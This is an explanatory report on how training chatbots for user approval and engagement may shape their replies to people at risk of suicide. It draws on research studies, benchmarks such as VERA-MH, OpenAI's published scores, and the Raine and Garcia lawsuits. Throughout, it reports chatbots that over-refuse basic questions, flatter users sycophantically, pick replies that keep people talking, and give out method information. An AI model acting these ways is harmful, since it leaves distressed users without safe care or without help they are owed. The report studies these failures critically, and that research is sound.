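In one of the paper's comparisons, a user says their day is going badly. The reply with the lower predicted chance of receiving a heart expressed sympathy and asked what was on their mind. The higher-scoring reply omitted that question, reassured the user that tough times are temporary, and listed resources. The resources would help someone who might be suicidal, but omitting the question could be serious. Training on approval can therefore move a chatbot away from clinical practice without making it agree with a user's hopelessness.

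Most of the missing questions were probably routine offers of more help, and the paper reports no results for suicide or self-harm. But Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people are more likely to talk about their feelings than when they make practical requests.

### Do biased ratings always produce a biased reward?

A bias in what users like doesn't automatically pass into a model. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied both the bias and whether it passes into a model. They searched more than 500,000 user-rated conversations for what they call disempowerment potential, which covers replies that could distort someone's view of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had higher thumbs-up rates than average in all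 three categories.

Users gave ratings well below average when there were signs that they had actually acted on the chatbot's words in ways that didn't fit their own values, often expressing regret. Ratings were still above average when there were signs that users had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't realised it was false. Ratings can reflect harm that users notice before they rate, but a person who accepts a chatbot's agreement that their life is hopeless may not recognise the harm until much later, if at all.

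Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, and used the reward model to choose the best. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones. The reward model didn't correct the problem, but it also didn't reproduce the preference seen in the raw thumbs data, which is the strongest evidence here against assuming that biased ratings must make a model worse.

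The comparison has limits. Users rated whole conversations instead of single replies, and nobody knows how they would have rated different replies. Disempowerment is also not the same as an unsafe reply about suicide. Sharma and colleagues say that immediate safety should come before empowerment in a crisis, and firmly telling someone to get help now might be right even though it makes a decision for them. The researchers found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million, but did not report approval rates for conversations involving suicidal ideation.

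Shapira and colleagues help explain why the bias appears in some places and not others. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with public reward models. For about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. So the same training can increase sycophancy on some subjects and reduce it on others, and a company that measured only the average could miss the increase.

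Two of their mathematical results are relevant to crisis conversations. The first is that a reward model can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, if they reject the worst agreeing replies strongly enough. As an invented example, suppose agreement wins 55% of the time in each of nine comparisons but only 10% of the time in a tenth. The usual reward model averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives a result slightly against agreement. Clinicians who strongly rejected a few dangerous replies could therefore outweigh a mild general preference for agreeable ones, if their judgements were in the same data.

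Training also amplifies an unsafe reply very little if the original model almost never gives it. This is somewhat reassuring for obviously unsafe replies to an opening message, because current chatbots rarely write them. It is less reassuring for replies several messages into a conversation, after the user has refused help, when chatbots' behaviour varies much more.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own messages than when independent raters score them. If that's right, user ratings are a worse source of training data than the paid raters' judgements that developers have traditionally used. The conjecture is plausible, because someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to reward a reply that shares it, but they have not tested it. Their questions also had factual answers, whereas there is no reference answer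 for whether a reply will improve someone's life.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautiously states that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. This caution seems about right, because the ratings are biased but developers have some control over how much of that bias reaches the model.

### Training on engagement

Some developers reward how much people use a chatbot instead of how much they like its replies. This reward is a separate term in the formula, wₑE, where E might be the chance that the user sends another message or returns next month. It can favour different replies than an approval reward would, because someone may like a reply and then close the app, or dislike one and stay to argue.

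In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe an early and unusually open case from their work with Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained a reward model on users' past conversations to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, usually four, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. This method didn't involve retraining the chatbot.

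Selecting replies in this way can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of its drafts discourage the user from leaving and the reward model always scores those highest. If the app picks from four drafts, 34% of the replies it sends will discourage the user from leaving. If it picks from 16, 81% will.

Conversations became up to 70% longer in tests by Irvine and colleagues. They also ran a 30-day test of three reward models, each predicting a different aspect of the user's reaction.

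| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for a different reply, star ratings and return visits, but reported no measure of safety or wellbeing. The reward model that produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest users, so conversation length and return visits capture different kinds of engagement. A reward model trained to predict user approval, in the form of four-star ratings, the highest users could give, changed conversation length by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error.

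The way they labelled the data would be a particular problem in a crisis. To predict whether users would keep talking, they marked the last reply before a user left, or in some versions the last few replies, as a failure. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop chatting and call their sister, its last reply counts as a failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of users would keep talking after an invitation to say more, and 40% after a suggestion to call someone tonight. The invitation would then have an advantage of 0.4wₑ, whatever happened to the people who left.

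Meta's Love reward pushed in the opposite direction, towards saying goodbye too soon. Either habit could be harmful, because a person in crisis may need a chatbot to stay with them long enough to learn whether they are safe and then help them reach someone else. A heart reaction or another message from the user doesn't show whether the chatbot did this.

Williams and colleagues note that a man died by suicide in 2023 after talking to a chatbot on Chai's app, and that the chatbot's reported behaviour resembled what they saw in their experiments. They suggest that engagement training could have contributed to the behaviour, but they had no evidence about what led the chatbot to write those replies, and no chatbot could be the single cause of a death.

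More recent work supports the general concern. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write social media posts for a simulated audience of 20 people. For each news story, a model wrote competing posts, and the researchers trained it on the one that most of the audience preferred. When they also trained the models on the audience's comments, posts encouraging harmful behaviour stayed rare but rose from 1.60% to 1.86% for one model (a relative increase of about 16%) and from 0.98% to 1.37% for the other (about 40%).

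Disinformation nearly tripled in one model but fell by more than a quarter in the other, so training for popularity can have different side effects in different models. El and Zou call their outcome "engagement", but the simulated audience was choosing between two posts, which is closer to approval. They also studied public posts instead of private conversations. The results suggest that training for popularity can increase harmful content even when the instructions tell a model to stay truthful, but they provide little evidence about how it would reply to one distressed person.

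The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommendation system, argues for training directly on users' behaviour. A reward model only predicts what users want, and a system can learn to exploit its mistakes. Real behaviour leaves fewer to exploit. In live tests, training on behaviour increased time spent in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for a reward model.

The argument is reasonable for errors in predicting what people will do, which do occur, as Meta's model showed with its repeated goodbyes. But it doesn't address cases where the prediction is correct and what people do is bad for them. If someone in despair really will keep talking to a chatbot that agrees with them, measuring this more accurately makes the training worse for that person.

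It is less clear whether engagement shaped ChatGPT's replies. The Decoder summarises a New York Times investigation that found OpenAI had optimised the chatbot to increase use. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025) adds that the investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, and that OpenAI kept the sycophantic behaviour because it brought users back. Both articles are second-hand accounts, and neither establishes that engagement was part of the training reward. A company can keep a sycophantic model in use because people return to it, without rewarding engagement in training. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for.

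After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could help with crisis conversations if OpenAI asks people weeks later whether a reply was good for them. It would help much less if the company measured satisfaction by whether users came back. At Meta, users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, so rewarding return visits may partly favor the same replies as rewarding approval. And someone who has recovered or started talking to a relative instead may have no reason to return.

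## How chatbots perform against suicide-prevention guidance

Companies rarely disclose exactly what they reward in training, but researchers can test the finished chatbot. Most tests compare its replies with what clinicians would want, so they can find faults even in replies that users like. Earlier tests mostly used single questions, but newer ones simulate whole conversations, which expose problems that a single question can't.

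### Single questions

The best-known test of single replies comes from Ryan McBain and other researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They wrote 30 questions about suicide. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists then rated each question from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone could use the answer to attempt suicide, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered it directly. They ran the test in October 2024, according to the news site 404 Media, so it covers older models.

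All three chatbots always declined to answer the questions that clinicians rated very high risk and encouraged the user to seek help, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between these extremes, the clinicians' ratings made little difference to whether the chatbots answered. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones, and both ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions whose answers could make an attempt more dangerous.

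The gap between 78% and 73% means less than it seems to, because the high-risk category contained only five questions. If ChatGPT had always declined just one of the questions it always answered, its figure would have dropped by 20 points. Asking each question 100 times shows how consistently a chatbot responds to it, but doesn't make the five questions more representative of what people ask.

Chatbots can also fail by declining to answer. Gemini refused even basic questions about suicide statistics, and ChatGPT often avoided a question about where someone with suicidal thoughts could find help online. A chatbot that declined every question would appear safe on the dangerous ones but would not help a person looking for support.

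*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three later OpenAI models. All three answered the very-low-risk questions every time and the low-risk ones 89–93% of the time, but they differed more on the higher-risk questions.

| Clinicians' rating of the question | Questions | GPT-5 answered directly | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium risk | 10 | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% |
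| High risk | 5 | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Very high risk | 6 | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 generally answered questions less often the higher clinicians rated their risk. The newer GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones. It answered high-risk questions 13.7% of the time, and nearly all of those answers were to a single question that it answered 81% of the time.

The study compared the OpenAI models with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work. Ash never answered a high-risk question directly, but it directly answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions and 27% of the low-risk ones. Stamatis and colleagues regard this as better adjusted to risk, though it looks closer to Gemini's general avoidance in 2024. Ash may have been asking users why they wanted to know, which would often be a good reply. The test counts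 only direct answers, so its results don't separate caring questions from flat refusals.

Chatbots have a similar problem with middling cases when asked to estimate risk. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study in which ChatGPT and Gemini, taken together, rated the most urgent cases among veterans lower than mental health professionals did, and the least urgent cases higher. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, which is unlikely to reassure someone who avoids professionals for fear of being held in hospital.

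### Warm replies and appropriate ones

Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 29 mental health chatbots in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025). They sent each chatbot a fixed series of messages in which the suicide risk gradually increased, following the Columbia scale. None met the criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard that the researchers called marginal, and 14 were inadequate. Common faults included failing to provide emergency contact details and misunderstanding the context.

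Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* concludes from the study that chatbots aren't ready to support people in a suicidal crisis on their own. That is fair for the products tested, but the pass rate was zero partly because the standard for passing was demanding. The most common fault also seems to be mostly fixed in the leading general-purpose chatbots, since nearly all first replies in the September 2026 audit by Nepal and colleagues recommended outside help.

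*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared warmth with safety, which neither of the two tests above did. A researcher played a teenager in three situations (suicidal ideation, sexual assault and substance use) with each of 25 popular chatbots. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

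| Rating | All 75 conversations | 30 with general assistants | 45 with companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top rating for empathy | 62.7% | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Top rating for clinical appropriateness | 46.7% | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Recognised that the user needed more care | 60.0% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 36.0% | 73.3% | 11.1% |

Forty-seven conversations got the top rating for empathy and 35 got it for appropriateness, so at least 12 got it for empathy but not for appropriateness. A user might give those conversations a thumbs-up when a clinician would not. At least nine of the 12 came from companion chatbots, which play friends, partners or characters.

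Companion chatbots did worse on empathy as well as safety, so many of them may simply be weaker products rather than ones that trade safety for warmth. Fewer than half of them had a published policy on self-harm, while all ten general assistants did. The percentages cover all three situations. Brewster and colleagues say the ratings were comparable across them, but only 25 of the conversations were about suicide.

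### Why long conversations are harder

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates those safeguards.

In the most often quoted figures, GPT-4o scored 100% for avoiding unsafe replies to single prompts requesting self-harm instructions, and 73.5% on a multi-turn test, which scores a model over a conversation of several exchanges. OpenAI says in the system card for GPT-5, the safety report that accompanied the model, that it designed the multi-turn test to be more challenging than the older one and therefore expects lower scores. Because the conversations differ in difficulty as well as length, the gap doesn't measure how much GPT-4o's safeguards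 weakened as conversations got longer.

Longer conversations also give a chatbot more chances to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that every reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe. In a test of single replies, 99% would be safe, but only about 74% of 30-reply conversations would have no unsafe replies. A test that fails a whole conversation for one unsafe reply can therefore show a much lower pass rate for longer conversations, even if the safeguards haven't weakened.

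OpenAI suggests that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange. This describes the problem more than it explains it, and several causes are plausible.

Chatbots may respond less safely in very long conversations partly because of the amount of accumulated text. Each reply takes the earlier conversation into account, but after hundreds of messages, a disclosure near the beginning is a tiny part of it, and the model may give it too little weight. Developers have probably also trained the model on far more short conversations than very long ones, so its safe behavior may not extend to the long ones.

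The chatbot's own replies are also part of that text, which could make it drift towards the user's view. If the person who lost their job talks to it all night, the chatbot might agree that the year was terrible, then that their former employer was unfair, and then that few people would understand. Each reply may be reasonable. But after so much agreement, the most natural continuation is to agree again, and there may be no single message at which the chatbot clearly should have stopped agreeing.

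If a chatbot stores a person's bleakest account of their life as fact, memory could carry the drift into later conversations. Memory can also help, because a disclosure from last week is a reason to ask about safety today. In May 2026, OpenAI announced updates intended to help ChatGPT detect risk that emerges gradually.

Fictional framing is another possible cause. If a chatbot treats everything in a long conversation as fiction, it may miss that a character's situation has come to resemble the user's.

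The evidence is mixed on whether giving an innocent-sounding reason for a request makes chatbots more likely to reply harmfully. Stamatis and colleagues sent models prompts that invited harmful content about suicide and self-harm, with and without such a reason. Adding the reason raised the rate of harmful replies from 44% to 54% for GPT-5.1 and from 0.4% to 10% for Ash, but the rate barely changed for GPT-5 (12% to 13%) and fell for GPT-5.2 (29% to 23%). In a separate test, in which a user tries over several messages to persuade the model to comply, all the models behaved safely nearly every time.

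None of the studies discussed here separates these causes. Researchers could separate them by ending many simulated conversations with the same message and varying only what came before. If safety fell after 100 messages about cooking, length alone would be the cause. If it fell only after 100 gloomy messages that the chatbot had agreed with, drift would be more likely. Running the same conversations with memory on and off would isolate its effect.

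### A model that withdrew

A chatbot can also get worse over a conversation without becoming more agreeable. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 clinicians and trainees play fictional clients in July 2025. The researchers were from Sentio University, which trains therapists, and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. Each client sent seven messages, each disclosing a different risk factor, such as hopelessness, a stressful event or a past suicide attempt. The order varied between clients. After each reply, the clinician marked whether the model had acknowledged the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a specific resource, and invited the client to keep talking.

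The open model OLMo-2-32b nearly always showed empathy and encouraged clients to seek support. It named a specific resource in 41% of its replies and invited the client to continue the conversation in only 14%. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client's message was about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% by the seventh message, about a sixth of the chance at the first message.

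Over the same seven messages, the odds that the model would acknowledge the risk rose by about 62% every two messages. So the accumulated text seems to have made the model more likely to recognize risk but less likely to continue the conversation. Judd and colleagues worry that someone who has just disclosed something painful may experience this withdrawal as rejection.

The study tested a single model, which was less capable than the leading commercial ones. Every new message also added a risk factor, so the study can't show whether the model withdrew because the conversation was longer or because the client seemed to be in more danger. Each clinician rated only their own conversations, so nobody checked whether two clinicians would have marked the same reply alike. Even so, the study identified a problem that a test for forbidden content would miss, because none of the withdrawn invitations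 would have broken a rule about dangerous information.

### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH is an automated test as well as the scoring guide for which clinicians at Spring Health rated 90 conversations. The current version of the test has three steps (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*).

1. **A model plays the user.** Clinicians helped create 100 personas. Thirty have high suicide risk, 30 medium, 30 low, and ten have none, so that the test can detect false alarms. A language model plays each persona in two separate conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot under test. Early simulated users were unrealistically polite, so the researchers told the model to write more like real users and to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful.
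2. **A second model judges the conversation.** It answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about five things: whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of what an AI should do. The questions about the most serious failures come first. A chatbot gets the top rating in an area only if the judge finds no failure there.
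3. **The software adds up the ratings.** The result is a grid with the share of conversations that received each rating in each area. There is no overall score, because a single number could hide a dangerous weakness in one area behind good results in the others.

The yes-or-no questions were a response to the original judge model's failures. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) reported that this model gave the same rating as individual clinicians only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the area, and tended to be more lenient. In the 2026 validation, Bentley and colleagues found that the main judge model's agreement with the majority view of three clinicians was 0.81, and that three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. The clinicians agreed with one another about as well (0.77).

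The judge models agreed well with clinicians on average but still made serious mistakes. The clinicians' majority gave the worst rating, "high potential for harm", 106 times, and the four judge models each caught between 82 and 90 of these cases, missing 15–23%. The main judge wrongly gave this rating about as often as it missed it, so its overall rates were close to the clinicians'. The test is therefore more reliable for comparing chatbots than for deciding whether a particular conversation was safe.

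The simulated users are a weaker part of the test. Clinicians found their way of communicating only somewhat realistic, and their openness about suicidal thoughts matched their instructions just 36.5% of the time. This is a limitation because people who only hint at their thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise. All the simulated users were adults. The validation also used an earlier version with ten personas and a limit of 20 turns, so it can't establish how well the test measures what happens after hundreds of messages. VERA-MH starts each conversation fresh, so memory of earlier conversations can't affect the results.

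The clinicians rated GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The most common serious fault by far was failing to confirm whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, which clinicians recorded in 53% of ratings for that area. In 15%, the chatbot failed to give a specific 24-hour crisis resource, and in 3.7% it shared information about potential suicide methods. Clinicians recorded a serious case of excessive validation in only one of 270 ratings.

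This suggests that chatbots agree with a user's hopelessness, which is dangerous, much less often than they reply kindly but never ask the necessary question. The simulated users may not have pressed for agreement as persistently as some real people, and 20 turns may be too few for much drift. But developers who looked only for sycophancy would miss most of the serious failures that these clinicians found.

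### Scores for newer models

OpenAI publishes more scores on self-harm than the other developers discussed here, but they are hard to compare over time. The company reported different results for what appear to be the same versions of GPT-5, first in an October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations and then a month later in the system card for GPT-5.1. The scores come from a grading model that checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's own content policy, so a bare refusal can pass even though clinicians would mark it down.

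| What the test covered | When reported | GPT-5, August version | GPT-5, October version | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | October 2025 | 87.4% | 93.3% | – |
| Self-harm intent | November 2025 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Self-harm instructions | October 2025 | 80.5% | 89.0% | – |
| Self-harm instructions | November 2025 | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |

The October update raised the score for instructions by 8.5 points in both reports. It also raised the score for intent by almost six points in the first report, but not in the second. The test conversations may have changed, or the scores may vary a lot from one run to the next. Either way, a difference of a few points between two models shouldn't count as progress unless it appears repeatedly.

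The Decoder reports two more OpenAI figures from October 2025. The share of replies about suicide that met the company's standards rose from 77% to 91% after OpenAI retrained the model with clinicians' help, and the new model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. The two figures probably come from different tests. If they were comparable, they would imply that long conversations are safer than others, the reverse of what OpenAI had said in August.

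In March 2026, OpenAI began publishing results from simulated extended conversations, a method closer to VERA-MH. The GPT-5.3 Instant system card lists self-harm scores of 84.5% for GPT-5.1, 92.0% for GPT-5.2 and 91.1% for GPT-5.3. The last two are too close to rank with confidence. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried GPT-5.3 with real users, and said it would investigate why the offline and live results differed.

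OpenAI tests its models on unusually difficult conversations and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. A score of 91% therefore doesn't mean that 9% of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 108,000 people, get an unsafe reply. The number could be much smaller, but OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to calculate it.

In an independent evaluation in spring 2026, Belli and colleagues ran VERA-MH on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. A newer audit by Nepal and colleagues covers more chatbots. The big differences it found appeared only later in conversations, after the user had refused help, so single-question tests can't detect them.

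### Real conversations

Simulated users may not write like real ones, so Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 randomly chosen conversations between Ash and its users. A language model flagged 800 as possibly involving suicidal ideation or self-injury. Ash's separate safety system, which detects such messages and displays crisis resources, had already identified 456 of the 800. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 cases that the safety system had missed. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those cases. The other three involved self-injury but not suicide.

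This result is encouraging, but the reported failure rate of 0.38% is too low. It divides the three failures by all 800 flagged conversations, including 264 in which clinicians found neither suicidal ideation nor self-injury. Among the 80 confirmed cases, the rate is 3.75%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that the true number of failures could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations that the language model hadn't flagged. They also searched the second half of the sample less thoroughly, requiring flags from three of four runs instead of one, and found no failures there.

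In one of the three cases, the user left positive feedback, saying the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation. Ash had provided crisis resources a week earlier and did so again three days later, but this conversation was still a failure by the audit's standard. A clinician might reasonably agree with either the audit or the user, depending on how much danger the user had been in.

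### Causes and outcomes

None of the tests described here shows whether training on user approval caused a chatbot's failure. To find out, researchers would need to run a test such as VERA-MH on two models that differed only in how much weight their training gave to approval. Meta trained models that nearly fit this description, varying the weight on Love reactions, but it reported no results on suicide.

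The failures in these tests could have several causes. Approval training may have contributed, because Meta's approval-trained models asked fewer questions, and not asking was the most common serious fault in the VERA-MH validation. But a base model that had never learned to ask would fail in the same way. Approval training is a weaker explanation for the withdrawal that Judd and colleagues observed, since people tend to dislike being turned away. The withdrawal might instead come from safety training that teaches a model to hand risky conversations over to someone else.

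The tests also can't show that chatbots with better scores prevent suicide attempts or reduce distress, because none of them followed users afterward. Some improvements, such as withholding information about methods, very probably help. Others are less certain to help. For example, a developer could raise a score by having the chatbot repeat a crisis number in every reply, but some users would then stop reading the number or switch to a less careful product.

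## What the Character.AI and OpenAI lawsuits allege about training

Several lawsuits come close to asking courts to decide whether a company's training choices contributed to a particular person's death, which no benchmark can show. The plaintiffs describe chatbots that flattered users and held their attention when they needed protection. The companies deny responsibility. Five cases against Character.AI settled before trial and the OpenAI cases are still undecided, so most of the plaintiffs' claims about training have not been tested in court.

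### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, in a Florida federal court on October 22, 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of talking to characters on the app. She also sued Google and the app's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

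Garcia alleged that Character.AI designed its characters to seem like real people and to keep children talking, without adequate safeguards or warnings. She also alleged that it used children's conversations to train its models. That would not by itself mean that the company rewarded engagement, because a model can learn to imitate past conversations without being rewarded for making new ones longer.

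In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including product liability and negligence. At that stage a judge must assume the alleged facts are true, so Conway decided only whether they would support a legal claim. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises her two main conclusions. She treated the chatbot as a product, rather than a service as Character.AI had argued, because Garcia's claims focused on specific design features. The company had also argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway agreed that it could raise its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, which is narrower than ruling that such output is never speech. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an early appeal.

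In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the agreement doesn't show whether the app was defective or contributed to anyone's death. It also means no jury in these five cases will hear engineers testify about what the company rewarded in training. Other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's ruling, but courts in California don't have to follow it.

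### The design claims in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Their lawyer called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). The family argues that ChatGPT deepened Adam's hopelessness, whereas a trusted person would have responded with concern and urged him to get professional help (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

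The family's *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, details the design claims. Paragraphs 84 and 85 concern memory, which OpenAI switched on by default. The family alleges that ChatGPT used what it had stored about Adam's values and beliefs to write replies that would appeal to him, until it seemed to understand him better than any person could. In paragraph 86, the family objects to ChatGPT's human-like empathy. It wrote in the first person, expressed concern and was available at any hour, which the family says made it hard for a teenager to tell a designed response from real care.

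In paragraph 87 of the complaint, the family alleges that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to be sycophantic, flattering and validating users even in a crisis so that they would trust it, disclose more and keep talking. They allege in paragraph 88 that ChatGPT consistently selected replies that prolonged conversations, especially when Adam talked about his feelings. When he mentioned suicide, they say, it expressed concern and then continued the discussion, and it also gave him dangerous information alongside invitations to keep talking. His daily use rose from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025, according to paragraph 137.

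In these paragraphs, the family infers what OpenAI wanted from how ChatGPT behaved, which is understandable because they had Adam's conversations and OpenAI had the training records. But a model might invite someone to keep talking because it was trained to hold people's attention or because it was trained to stay with someone in distress. Judd and colleagues counted too few such invitations as a fault in their evaluation. The growth in Adam's use is also ambiguous, because people may talk to a chatbot more when they are getting worse. However, no guidance on suicide prevention would justify giving the dangerous information ChatGPT allegedly gave, whatever its training had rewarded.

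The family also alleges, in paragraphs 96 to 98, that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's release. They say Altman moved the launch up to May 13, 2024, a day before Google was due to present a new model. They also say he overruled staff who wanted more time and left one week for safety tests that should have taken months. They quote OpenAI's preparedness team describing the process as "squeezed". The quote is evidence of haste, but that team assesses catastrophic risks, so it doesn't establish that anyone skipped tests on suicide and self-harm.

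The family bases that claim on the later system card for GPT-5. In paragraphs 110 and 111 of the complaint, they infer from the card that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts. They contrast GPT-4o's perfect single-prompt score on self-harm instructions with its lower score on the harder multi-turn test.

### Did OpenAI loosen its rules on self-harm?

The amended complaint cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The family argues that OpenAI weakened its rules twice, the second time two months before Adam's death.

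| Rules | What they told ChatGPT to do | What the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | The rules banned any discussion of suicide (paragraphs 117–119) |
| May 2024 Model Spec | Help users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and not end the conversation | OpenAI removed the ban to increase engagement (paragraphs 116 and 120–123) |
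| February 2025 revision | Show empathy, gently suggest help, not encourage or enable self-harm, and never end the conversation | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and merely urged care (paragraphs 125–131) |

OpenAI published all three documents, so the changes are well documented, but their meaning is more open to argument. The 2022 wording that the family quotes covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and a teenager who says he feels suicidal isn't asking for that.

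A blanket refusal would also have been a poor rule to keep, and the 2024 rules were closer to the guidance for people responding to someone in distress. Some clinicians would prefer a stricter rule. Paragraph 142 cites a September 2025 open letter in which a group of them recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying it isn't human and directing the user to people who can help. That reply is closer to the old refusal, though it adds a referral.

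The family's objection to the instruction never to end a conversation is stronger. A model whose safeguards are failing may do more harm the longer it continues, although staying with someone is good advice for a listener who responds safely. In paragraph 105, the family also alleges that the rules required ChatGPT to assume good intentions and forbade it from asking users what they meant. If the family has read the rules correctly, and OpenAI applied them to crisis conversations, ChatGPT would have had trouble asking directly about suicidal thoughts, a step clinicians regard as essential.

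In paragraphs 78 to 82 of the complaint, the family points out that ChatGPT flatly refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and asks why OpenAI didn't treat suicide as strictly. The comparison works well for requests for dangerous information, where a firm refusal is right, but badly for disclosures of suicidal thoughts. Someone who discloses suicidal thoughts needs more from the reply than a refusal, unlike someone asking for a book.

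None of these rules required ChatGPT to endorse hopelessness or give dangerous information, and the 2025 revision prohibited encouraging self-harm and normalising harmful behaviour. The family argues in paragraphs 132 to 136 that the replies followed the pattern set by the rules, which was to acknowledge the feeling, reassure the user and continue the conversation. But replies like those the family describes would have broken the rules in important ways, so the rules can't fully explain them. Training on user approval might explain the rest, but so might weak safety training or safeguards that fail in long conversations.

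In paragraph 152, the family rejects the last of these explanations as a distraction from the rule changes and says that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. The disagreement matters in practice because a company would fix a bad rule by rewriting it, but weak safeguards by retraining the model.

### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Claims Journal (2025) reports that, according to the filing, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also says in the filing that Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before first using it and that people he had recently asked for help had ignored him.

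The two sides agree on some of this. The family's complaint includes a message in which Adam said his suicidal thoughts had begun years earlier, and the family doesn't deny that ChatGPT sometimes gave him a crisis number.

The significance of a hundred referrals depends on how often Adam disclosed suicidal thoughts and what else ChatGPT wrote in those replies. The complaint mentions days on which he exchanged hundreds of messages with it. A hundred referrals would cover 80% of his disclosures if he made 125, for example, but 10% if he made 1,000. A reply that contained both a crisis number and dangerous information would also count as a referral, even though it was unsafe.

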